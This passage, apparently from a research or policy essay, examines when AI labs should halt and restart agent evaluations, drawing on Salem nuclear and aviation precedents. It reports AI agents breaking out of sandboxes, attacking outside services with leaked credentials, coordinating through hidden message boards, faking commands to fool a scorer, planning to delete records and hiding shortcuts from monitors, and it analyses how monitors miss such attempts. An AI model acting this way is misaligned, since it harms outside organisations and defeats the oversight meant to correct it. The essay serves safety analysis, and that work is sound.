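Johnson's doubt affects only the first part of the definition, and the second part fits the attack better. OpenAI's agents had been told to solve test tasks, and they worked out for themselves how to break into another company. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". In OpenAI's defence, the definition describes what a model can do, and it is unclear whether that includes an attack that hundreds of agents carried out together, with help from passwords that other people had leaked.

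OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI said a later model, Astra, was the first it was designating Critical. This implies that the research model mainly responsible for the July attack was never rated Critical. OpenAI still stopped all training and use of that model on July 25 as part of its response to the incident.

In mid-August, when OpenAI suspected but had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, it continued some of Astra's training and evaluations under the strictest safeguards and put many others on hold. This may be consistent with the framework, which Nolan quotes as requiring a halt until OpenAI has "specified" suitable standards, because specifying standards is less demanding than meeting them.

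On either reading, the Critical level would not have required OpenAI to stop after the failed attempts of May 8 or July 6. The level depends on what a model can do, and a failed attempt is, if anything, slight evidence that it can't do something. Evaluations like ExploitGym also supply the evidence for the rating, so it usually comes after the test in which an agent might break out. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes, both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were rated Critical. Once a model has permanently passed a threshold, testers can't use that threshold to judge whether this week's breach attempts are more worrying than last week's.

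OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for models covered by the EU's AI Act, relies partly on legal thresholds for computing power. These thresholds are no better suited to deciding when to stop a test.

Another OpenAI commitment, which concerns behaviour more directly, is to guard against deceptive or unpredictable conduct when it uses a model rated High heavily for internal research. In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had skipped this safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Nolan quotes Johnson as responding that the model behind the July attack clearly had it. OpenAI could still argue that a test does not count as heavy internal use.

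OpenAI seems to accept that the framework needs to change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. In its technical report, OpenAI promised thresholds based on how models behave in training, with separate ones for immediate containment, repairs during a training run and repairs before the next run. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with guidelines for investigating misbehaviour. A rule about failed attempts would fit better into these plans than into a scale of dangerous abilities.

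### A possible set of triggers

The table below combines an automatic stop with a default pause. The second column lists what a machine would stop immediately, and the third lists what else people would have to stop within 30 minutes unless they could justify continuing.

| What the agent did | Stops at once | Stops within 30 minutes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Explored its surroundings, or read public pages in an online test | Nothing | Nothing |
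| Got past a boundary that its task told it to attack | Nothing | Nothing |
| Made one blocked attempt by a known method, with at least two tested barriers left | The run | Nothing more |
| Made a blocked attempt by a new method, or with one barrier left or an unknown number | The run | The evaluation |
| Kept trying the same boundary, alone or across several runs | Every run involved | The evaluation |
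| Exchanged messages or files with other runs through a channel nobody had given it for that purpose | Every run that can reach the channel | The evaluation, and any training that shares the channel |
| Faked or deleted records, or interfered with a monitor | The run | The evaluation, until people have checked the records another way |
| Defeated a barrier that was not part of its task | Every run behind the same barrier | The evaluation, and other tests of the same model |
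| Acted on an outside person or system, or made any outside connection from an offline test | The evaluation | All use of the model with tools |

If an action fits more than one row, the widest halt applies. To justify continuing, staff would have to explain the attempt and name a working barrier that would stop the next one. "The task was broken" would explain the attempt, but staff would still have to name the barrier.

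The number of barriers left is the most important factor, and the one testers are most likely to get wrong. A barrier should count only if someone has recently tested it against a model of similar ability. Otherwise a laboratory could count three barriers on a diagram while relying on only one, as Anthropic discovered it had been doing.

A new escape method should trigger a wider halt because engineers don't yet know where else it would work. Once they have tried it on their other sandboxes and fixed any weaknesses, it becomes a known method, and the next blocked attempt of that kind stops only one run. Following the table should therefore lead to fewer large halts over time, at least until a more capable model tries new methods.

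How many attempts count as "kept trying" depends on how strong the barriers are. In the earlier example, about 40 attempts were enough to justify a pause if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. At 1 in 1,000, four would be enough. The monitor has to count attempts across all runs, because 40 agents that each try once create about the same risk as one agent that tries 40 times.

Coordination triggers a wide halt immediately because other runs keep whatever the stopped agent has shared. Tampering does too, because staff may need the altered records to decide whether to continue. The tampering rule could be difficult to apply in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents faked commands to fool an automated scorer, not the people watching, but a person reading the log would still see a false command.

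When escape is the task, testers have to name the boundary the agent may attack and apply the other rows to everything behind it. In training, "the evaluation" would mean the group of tasks that share a sandbox or service, so staff would not have to stop a model's entire training run. Anthropic did something similar after its incidents: it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and resumed most of them before the rest.

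Staff should be free to choose a wider halt than the table requires, because some warning signs, like the notes to "the reviewer", will not fit any row. They should have to give a written reason for choosing a narrower one.

### How the table would have handled real cases

A table drawn up after these incidents will handle them well, so it is more useful to look for cases where it fails.

On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training tried and failed to get online through Artifactory. Nobody had established how many barriers lay beyond Artifactory, so the fourth row applies. Under that row, the run would have stopped at once. Half an hour later, staff would have had to pause every training task that relied on Artifactory, unless they could show what would stop the next attempt.

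This would have been an over-reaction on the evidence available that day. Many tasks used Artifactory, and one agent with a broken spreadsheet task had made one unsuccessful request. If similar failures were common, OpenAI would have spent much of May pausing and restarting. A milder rule for training might stop that agent's run and give engineers a working day to test the same method on Artifactory. That could have exposed the weakness before agents exploited it on May 26, without interrupting other runs.

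The wide halt would also have depended on someone noticing the attempt. According to OpenAI, its monitoring before the incident did not cover every training run with tools. The table has no row for the file that the agent happened to leave in Artifactory. The login allowed agents to write files, and a single unread file hardly counts as communication.

A clearer trigger came five days later, on May 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in another training run, which did have internet access, was looking for a missing file and searched Hugging Face with an access token that a stranger had accidentally exposed. Using somebody else's credential on an outside service belongs in the last row, and this happened 59 days before the main attack on Hugging Face. A monitor could have caught it by flagging any outgoing request that carried a credential the laboratory had not issued. On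 the same day, other agents began finding the notes left in Artifactory, and the exchanges that later developed from them belong in the row on coordination.

The table would have worked most easily on June 27, although the original alarm would not have been enough to suspend the evaluation. It reported only a port sweep, which counts as exploring in a hacking test. The responders then found agents exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. Under the table, either finding would have required them to suspend the evaluation unless they could name a barrier that would hold, which would have been difficult while agents controlled Artifactory. The table would not have helped with the next step, when OpenAI suspended its cyber evaluations on July 5 but restarted them too soon.

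The three failed requests of July 6 show how much can depend on the wording of a row. The rebuilt Artifactory blocked all three. Together they were repeated attempts on a boundary that OpenAI had repaired less than 12 hours earlier, but each could also be classed as a single attempt by a known method. In that case, if staff believed that two other barriers remained, only the individual runs would have stopped. After a break-in, the limit on repeated attempts should probably be one until someone has tested the repair.

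OpenAI's timeline also does not identify who or what made the requests, and an automatic system cannot freeze a run it cannot identify. The requests might have come from an engineer checking that the repair worked, in which case keeping the evaluations paused would have been unnecessary. But they were already paused, so waiting to find out would have done little harm. Laboratories could avoid this confusion by labelling their own tests of a barrier and treating any unlabelled attempt as coming from an agent.

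In AISI's July exercise, no agent attacked the sandbox, so the rows about blocked attempts and defeated barriers would not have triggered a pause. The last row would have suspended the exercise the first time an agent acted against an outsider, which could have been up to three days before the actual halt. The table would have been less effective against agents that benefited from what others had left behind. One agent posted an offer on GitHub to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. The posting would have triggered the last row, but an agent that only read it would have looked like any other visitor to a public page.

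The table could also be too strict for online tests like this one. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and some websites require visitors to register first. One agent that opened an account to download a tool would have halted work on all seven models. AISI could prevent this by listing approved download sites in advance and stopping only that agent's run if it registers anywhere else. Sending a message to a stranger or submitting code to someone's project would still suspend the whole exercise.

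## What does halting cost, and can it make things worse?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped far more work than they would have by following the table above after a single blocked attempt. Most of these halts came after agents had reached outside systems, so the resulting disruption largely reflects halting late.

### What the companies stopped

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
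| Anthropic | All changes to the tasks and scoring it used in reinforcement learning | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From the summer incidents until some time in August |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations | "Briefly" |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
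| OpenAI | ExploitGym | From July 20, with no restart announced by late August |
| OpenAI | The model behind most of the July attack, along with related models | From late July, with no restart announced by late August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold in late August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | About four weeks from late September |

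OpenAI had difficulty shutting down a family of models. Its staff reported on July 23 that they had stopped all work involving the family, but the company later found another saved version in light use and shut that down on July 29.

OpenAI also delayed Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. In late September OpenAI dropped one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not quite meet the bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). By mid-November the company was reporting safety ratings for a successor.

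OpenAI paused training a second time after the escape of September 20. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't help, it tried to reach Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly, and failed each time. It kept looking until it found a route through the service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI later discovered that agents had tried this route before, and that its monitor had rated some of those attempts less serious than they were.

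Ending the run after the model was blocked from a third search engine would have lost almost nothing, whereas the pause lasted about four weeks. But stopping would have prevented the pause only if somebody had then found the gap in the network controls, and a blocked request to Google doesn't reveal that gap. The earlier attempts that the monitor underrated were better clues.

Neither company's account gives the cost of its pauses. OpenAI wrote only that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also moved staff to security and safety work. Investigation also has costs. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models during their review of the July attack.

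### Losing the results of the test

When a run is stopped, evaluators don't find out what the model could have done. If the agents that test barriers are also the most capable ones, stopping them makes the model look weaker than it is. The laboratory might then release it with inadequate safeguards.

When only a few runs stop, testers can estimate the true success rate to within a narrow range. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs, of which 50 are stopped automatically, and agents solve 285 of the other 950. The true success rate is 28.5 percent if every stopped run would have failed, and 33.5 percent if every one would have succeeded. The laboratory can plan its safeguards around the higher figure. If 500 runs were stopped and agents solved 150 of the rest, the range would be 15 to 65 percent, and the laboratory would have learned very little.

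Letting suspicious runs continue doesn't guarantee a good measurement either. Many of the agents in OpenAI's July runs spent their time looking for ways to cheat, so their scores would have been a poor measure of their hacking skill. The transcripts did show a lot about how agents cooperate and deceive, but researchers can study much of that in simulations, as Anthropic and AISI did when they replayed their own incidents.

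A wider halt does more damage because it can delay safety research. When OpenAI restricted its research clusters in July, alignment researchers needed them too, and the company later gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to more secure environments. Until that work moved, the halt may have delayed some of the research that would make future halts less necessary. A laboratory can reduce this delay by deciding in advance which safety work to restore first.

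Developers can also find problems during a halt. During its month-long freeze in April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for training, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Engineers could have done some of this without a halt, but Anthropic's staff had been producing new environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and the freeze let the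 reviewers catch up.

### When nine alarms in ten are false

Suppose a laboratory carries out a million runs, and 100 of them contain a real breach attempt. Its monitor catches 95 percent of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs. It will raise 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones (0.1 percent of 999,900), so only 95 of 1,095 flags, or 8.7 percent, will be correct.

If those runs belong to 500 evaluations of 2,000 runs each, and the flags fall at random, about 89 percent of the evaluations will have at least one flag. A rule that suspended the whole evaluation at every flag would interrupt all of these, usually for no good reason, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

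Investigating every flag, on the other hand, would take about 2,200 hours at two hours per flag, or a little more than one engineer's working year. A laboratory that can pay for a million agent runs can probably afford that.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how often agents misbehave. With the same monitor, the results would be:

| Real attempts per million runs | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
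|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

False alarms are the main difficulty when models rarely try to break out. If models try as often as once in 100 runs, most alarms are real, and the laboratory's main problem is the models' behavior.

A second check can raise the share of flags that are real. Suppose another monitor, whose errors are independent of the first's, reviews each flag. It confirms 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false ones. About 86 real flags and 50 false ones would remain, so 63 percent would be real. However, the laboratory would miss about 14 real attempts instead of 5. It could avoid those extra misses by freezing the run at the first flag and using the second check only to decide whether to suspend the evaluation.

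A million runs is also a small number for these companies. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its incidents. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about 481,000 of them. To keep false flags to 1,000, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 481,000.

The companies already have more cases than they can easily handle. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to Parekh's (2026) summary of the report in *AI*, these include escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors. If there were 30,000 incidents and each took two hours to investigate, the work would occupy 30 engineers for a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had gone more slowly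 than it would have liked.

These incidents aren't equivalent to the 1,095 flags in the example. Some came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and we can't tell from the total how many were serious. Some were months old. For example, OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June, but the activity became public only in September. So part of the backlog is warnings that nobody dealt with when they occurred. Halting every evaluation in response to each one would have been unworkable, but they still have to be investigated.

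### Can stopping an agent teach it to hide?

A model that loses points whenever someone sees it misbehave may learn either to behave well or to avoid being seen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, reports evidence of the second outcome. In one training run, the company mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a large improvement on a monitor that read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

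Google penalized what the model wrote, and a model can avoid that kind of penalty by leaving a sentence out. A halt usually responds to what an agent does. To avoid a halt triggered by network traffic, the agent has to give up the traffic or disguise it, which is harder. Google's result is therefore stronger evidence against punishing a model's reasoning than against stopping its actions. But companies can make this mistake without noticing. Anthropic found that it, too, had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs.

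Stopping runs could create a similar incentive during training, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent tries to break out of its sandbox because its task is broken. A monitor stops 95 percent of open attempts but only 30 percent of disguised ones. A stopped run earns nothing, and an attempt that isn't stopped has a one in five chance of earning a point. An open attempt then earns 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points on average, and a disguised one earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Without the monitor, both would earn 0.2, and the agent would gain nothing by disguising its attempt.

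The laboratory could discard stopped runs instead of giving them a score of zero. The model would then learn nothing directly from being stopped. This would only partly solve the problem, because training would still reward successes that got past the monitor. If agents tried both methods equally often, 14 out of every 15 of those successes would be disguised.

A better solution is to make reporting a broken task more rewarding than either kind of attempt, for example by giving the agent 0.3 points for a correct report. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders, which score a model's work, to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The graders have to be accurate, or a model could earn points by declaring every hard task broken. Anthropic changed its classifier for training so that models would have no incentive to evade it, and it kept some high-risk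 environments paused until people could review them by hand. Removing a bad task takes away the reward for both open and disguised attempts.

Not intervening also affects what a model learns. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The company's ordinary models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. If a laboratory lets successful breach attempts earn rewards in training because it fears teaching concealment, the model may learn both to break out and to hide.

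An evaluation doesn't change the model, so the risk that stopping it will teach the model concealment is a weak reason to let it continue. However, if developers repeatedly test several versions of a model and keep whichever sets off the fewest alarms, they may select one that hides its attempts well. The stop can also influence the model if staff later use the transcripts for training. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping evaluation records out of its training data.

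Agents that expect someone to check can hide things during an evaluation even if the evaluation teaches them nothing new. OpenAI's July agents expected their scorer to reject improperly obtained answers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen such an answer, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Some researched ways to edit or delete their own records. Testers should therefore tell agents clearly what is off limits but say as little as possible about how the monitor works.

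So far, agents have been fairly bad at hiding their intentions. The July agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. A laboratory that wants to keep agents' intentions visible can use the chain of thought to stop a run, but should make sure the resulting penalty never becomes a training signal.

### A reason not to look

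If a company has to halt an evaluation whenever it detects an escape attempt, it can avoid halts by detecting fewer attempts. Monitoring only half of its runs would roughly halve the number of halts without making any agent safer.

Companies had large gaps in their monitoring even without this incentive. Before the summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. On September 20, OpenAI's system for detecting unusual web-address lookups did not cover the training environment that its agent escaped from. Nothing published about either gap suggests that anyone left it open on purpose, but a strict halting rule would give managers a reason to delay closing such gaps.

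This incentive also affects outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their findings might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. By the time they published, OpenAI had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general about the Hugging Face incident, according to Sabin. A company that investigates carefully and publishes what it finds may also get some credit, though that is a modest reward compared with a subpoena. In July, Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards and for describing the episode in detail.

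The obvious remedy is to let the test run only while it is monitored, as OpenAI now does when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. Switching off the monitor would then stop the test instead of letting it continue.

A company could still install a monitor that catches very little, so somebody has to measure how well it works. Testers could plant 100 fake breach attempts among ordinary runs and count how many the monitor flags. A month without alarms is reassuring if the monitor flags 95 of them, but means very little if it flags 20. Protecting employees who report a neglected monitor would also help.

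Larger halts also give managers more incentive to overlook escape attempts. A manager would gain almost nothing by overlooking them if each detected attempt froze one run for 30 minutes, but would be considerably tempted if each one shut down a release candidate for a month. This is a good reason to keep the automatic response small, even though a larger one might seem safer.

### Falling behind rivals

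A laboratory that pauses while its competitors continue may lose customers, researchers, investors and influence over how the technology develops, and a less careful company could take the lead. This matters a lot to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing for trillion-dollar stock-market listings when they paused training, according to Fortune (2026).

There are signs that such pressure affects policy. Axios notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it discovered certain dangerous capabilities, but weakened that language in February 2026. The article also cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe. Even so, both companies paused some training that summer, within weeks of each other and apparently without any agreement. They will pause when the evidence is bad enough, but in these cases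 the evidence included attacks on other organisations.

The objection is much stronger against a long training pause than against suspending one evaluation. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about six weeks in total, which is as long as about 40 one-day halts of the same work. Most failed attempts would justify a much smaller halt than one of these. A laboratory worried about its competitors therefore has some reason to make small halts early, if they reduce the chance of a long one later.

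Early halts won't always prevent a large one. OpenAI lost two days of cyber testing when it halted on July 5, and the halt prevented nothing because the company restarted without understanding what its agents were doing. If early halts lead to equally poor investigations, the laboratory will lose time to both the small halts and the large one.

A pause long enough to change who is ahead probably takes more than good intentions from one company. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman autonomous systems. Anthropic also distinguishes between one company slowing itself down and a whole industry doing so, and has called for a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate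 the latter. A laboratory can freeze a suspicious run or keep one evaluation closed for an afternoon without waiting for either proposal to succeed.

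## What must be shown before testing resumes?

A halt makes the next run safer only if people use the time to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's two-day halt in July 2026 achieved little because its responders only fixed a software flaw. The operators of the Salem nuclear plant made a similar mistake in 1983, when they restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic shutdown had failed.

### Two failures at Salem

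On February 22, 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant was starting up when part of its electrical supply failed and set off many alarms. The shift supervisor ordered a manual shutdown, and an operator used a switch to shut the reactor down. At almost the same moment, the protection system had signalled for an automatic shutdown because a steam generator was short of water. The two breakers that should have responded to that signal stayed closed until the operator's switch opened them through a separate mechanism.

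Nobody noticed the first failure, because the reactor had shut down when it should have. The plant's owner reviewed every shutdown but had no formal procedure for doing so. Three days later the unit was starting up again when both breakers failed a second time. The operators shut it down by hand after about 30 seconds. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), they took about half an hour to recognise that the automatic system had failed. NRC staff arrived the next day and began asking questions. The owner found the first failure only after that, when it reread a computer printout from February 22.

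Neither event harmed anyone, but the NRC considered the failure serious because, at full power, pressure in the reactor system would have risen considerably unless the operators acted quickly.

The breakers had also been repaired after one on Unit 2 failed to open on January 6. Workers cleaned and lubricated the trip mechanisms on both units, but the work order classed the job as unrelated to safety, so quality inspectors did not review it. The workers used an unapproved lubricant that may have made the breakers stick, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. On February 20 both breakers worked properly in real shutdowns, but the repair had not fixed the fault, and two days later both jammed.

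### What the regulators asked for

The manufacturer tested each new trip mechanism 25 times, and the owner tested it ten more times after installing it. Even 35 successes in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that a mechanism fails less than about 8 percent of the time, so the NRC also investigated why the old ones had jammed. When it checked the retraining, it sampled five operators' test papers and found that only one listed the seven steps for a failed automatic shutdown without a mistake. A month after the second failure, the NRC reported good progress on equipment and training but less on the "more complicated and important" management problems.

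That July the NRC wrote to every company operating or building an American reactor. *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) asked for a review program to ensure that the causes of any unplanned shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". (ATWS is the industry's abbreviation for an event in which the automatic shutdown fails.) The guidelines in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* set four conditions for a restart:

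1. The reviewers have found the root cause and the sequence of events.
2. Staff have taken at least near-term action to correct the cause.
3. The reviewers have confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

If the plant does not meet every condition, an independent committee examines the event. Restarting requires agreement from both a manager at shift supervisor level or above and an engineer trained to analyse how a reactor behaves when something goes wrong. If either refuses, the plant stays shut until the committee has reviewed the case. Staff must preserve the physical evidence so that the committee can reach its own view.

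The third condition would have exposed the failure of February 22, and AI laboratories could easily copy it. A reviewer should record what ended a run as well as that it ended. Anthropic's four incidents all ended without a tester intervening, while OpenAI's staff had to stop the September 20 run by hand because the automatic stop failed. A log that recorded only "run ended" would not distinguish OpenAI's run from the other four.

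### Repairing the hole and explaining the behaviour

OpenAI's responders found and corrected a cause before the July 7 restart. That might have been enough at a nuclear plant, where a mechanical fault such as a worn latch can simply be repaired. But an agent may well look for another way out, so a laboratory also has to explain why it tried to escape.

The leaders handling the July incident approved the restart without understanding what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI later found that after the restart, agents built a new message board, writing their notes as folder names instead of files. Responders had preserved the old server's storage, which presumably included the first board, so the evidence, like the Salem printout, was available but not understood.

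The September 20 escape shows the same distinction within a single run. Zinner (2026) reports in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that after the agent reached a public chatbot, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues about the blogger it was trying to identify. In the other four, it asked for help with searching the web, loading sites and escaping the sandbox another way. Closing the gap it had used would have ended the conversation, but those four questions suggest that the agent would have kept looking for other gaps.

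A good explanation lets testers make a prediction they can check. When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents and gave the model a working way to quit, the model quit every time. This is strong evidence that the lack of an exit contributed to the original behaviour, and it suggests providing one as a remedy.

Explanations can take months, however. Anthropic had restarted its internal cyber evaluations by August 31, before it had finished studying the models' behaviour, and in September its replays overturned its first explanation. If testing had to wait for a full explanation, many evaluations would stay paused for months. A laboratory can reasonably restart sooner if it assumes that the agent will try again, rather than that the behaviour was a fluke, and tests its barriers and monitors against another attempt.

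### What the companies checked

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each research workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Reviewing workloads separately takes longer than approving them all at once, but a mistaken approval restarts only one workload.

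Those checks mainly concerned the environment. OpenAI set a condition about behaviour for its largest planned training run, which had to wait until smaller runs and tests provided "more evidence of alignment". The company did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI tested its repairs much harder before resuming frontier training in October than it had in July. It attacked its own containment and found gaps, as well as communication between isolated tasks. Its leaders had missed the meaning of that behaviour in July.

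In September OpenAI also set a longer-term aim of making safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence. Other dangerous industries already use them. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

Before restarting its own cyber evaluations, Anthropic installed its live classifier, moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach something outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, without compromising any outside system, and was still fixing them when it announced the restart. Outside testers could resume once they committed to Anthropic's new rules.

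Anthropic had carried out a more demanding review that spring, before its incidents came to light. Staff had traced the company's accidental training on the chain of thought to several configuration errors and found other faults in code that had become messy over time. During the April freeze, central teams rebuilt the underlying software while each training environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before it was used in another training run.

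This review rightly put the burden of proof on whoever wanted an environment restored. Its weak point was that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings, and Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

A team can also meet every criterion for returning to normal work and still leave a gap that the criteria don't cover. In a parallel effort to improve security that spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. But the company admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where its incidents happened.

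### Should the standard be public?

On July 20, OpenAI described how it had ended one pause and restored limited internal access to its long-running model. It relied on the replays mentioned earlier, in which its new monitor missed only misbehaviour that the company judged minor. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that nobody outside the company knows what standard this met. It also calls OpenAI's rule for ending a halt at the Critical level circular, because the rule requires safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard" and that standard is unpublished. A literature search for the post found many thresholds for stopping but hardly any for resuming.

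The criticism is fair, although a useful standard doesn't need numbers. The NRC's four conditions have none, but they specify what reviewers must show and who can refuse, so an outsider can tell whether a company followed them. OpenAI's replays would satisfy only part of such a standard, because they tested whether the monitor could catch old misbehaviour but didn't examine why the model had misbehaved.

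### Who should approve a restart

The team running a test knows it best but also wants its results. At Salem, the NRC accepted a compromise in which the operations manager could approve a restart if the cause of the shutdown was clear and all the equipment had worked. Otherwise, a committee investigated and the plant's general manager decided. The NRC also found that the reviewers might misread the computer printouts, so the owner agreed to have a specialist read them before every restart. A laboratory could likewise ask an alignment researcher to read the transcripts before a security engineer closes an incident.

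A separate safety group has less reason to hurry. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses safeguards but only makes recommendations to management. Under the NRC's guidelines, by contrast, if one reviewer refuses, the plant stays shut until a committee has looked at the case. A separate safety group also needs people senior enough to refuse. By mid-August, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other current or former safety leaders had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

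Above that group, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Board members are unlikely to read transcripts, but they can decide whether a delayed release is worth the reduction in risk. They would need to hear the best argument against restarting as well as management's case for it.

Salem is also a good argument for outside review, because the owner found the first failure only after the NRC began asking questions. But the NRC could keep the reactor shut and paid an independent laboratory to examine the failed parts, whereas METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues left out its repair plans, and Anthropic was still planning its METR review when its evaluations resumed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards,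 whether by choice or because they have to, but at present the decision is entirely theirs.

Outside approval for every frozen run would be far too slow, so the approver should depend on the size of the halt. One possible division is:

| What people halted | Who approves the restart | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The engineer on duty and one person outside the team | The transcript, what stopped the run, and what would stop another attempt |
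| An evaluation | A safety group that can refuse | Related runs, sightings by other teams, and attacks on the repair |
| A model, or its training | Senior management, with a board committee able to refuse | A written safety case and the safety group's objections |
| Any work that harmed outsiders | The same people, after an outside review | For the outsider: original records, the repair plans and a chance to run the model |

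### A checklist

Whoever approves the restart of an evaluation could ask for written answers to six questions:

1. What ended the halted runs, and did every barrier and automatic stop work as intended?
2. What was the agent trying to obtain, and why did it go outside the permitted route?
3. Has any other team seen similar behaviour, and has anyone searched earlier transcripts for it?
4. Has a model at least as capable attacked the repaired sandbox, including by routes that nobody has used before?
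5. If the behaviour is still unexplained, what will stop it next time, and when did someone last test that protection?
6. Who outside the team agreed to the restart, and did anyone object?

The third question would have been the most useful on July 7, because another OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May. If an answer is missing, testing can still resume on a limited basis, with 20 runs instead of 2,000, without the shared service, or with a person watching who can freeze the agents.

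## Should failed attempts be reported outside the laboratory?

Before restarting a test, a laboratory can ask its own teams whether they have seen similar behaviour, but the team that has may work for another company. Airlines in the United States had the same problem in 1974, when one crew narrowly escaped the kind of accident that later killed another airline's crew and passengers.

### The warning that stayed at one airline

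On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. When the controller cleared the crew for the approach, they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to United's own safety program, and United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

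In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report hazards and promised them limited immunity. Many were wary because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so the agency agreed to pay NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

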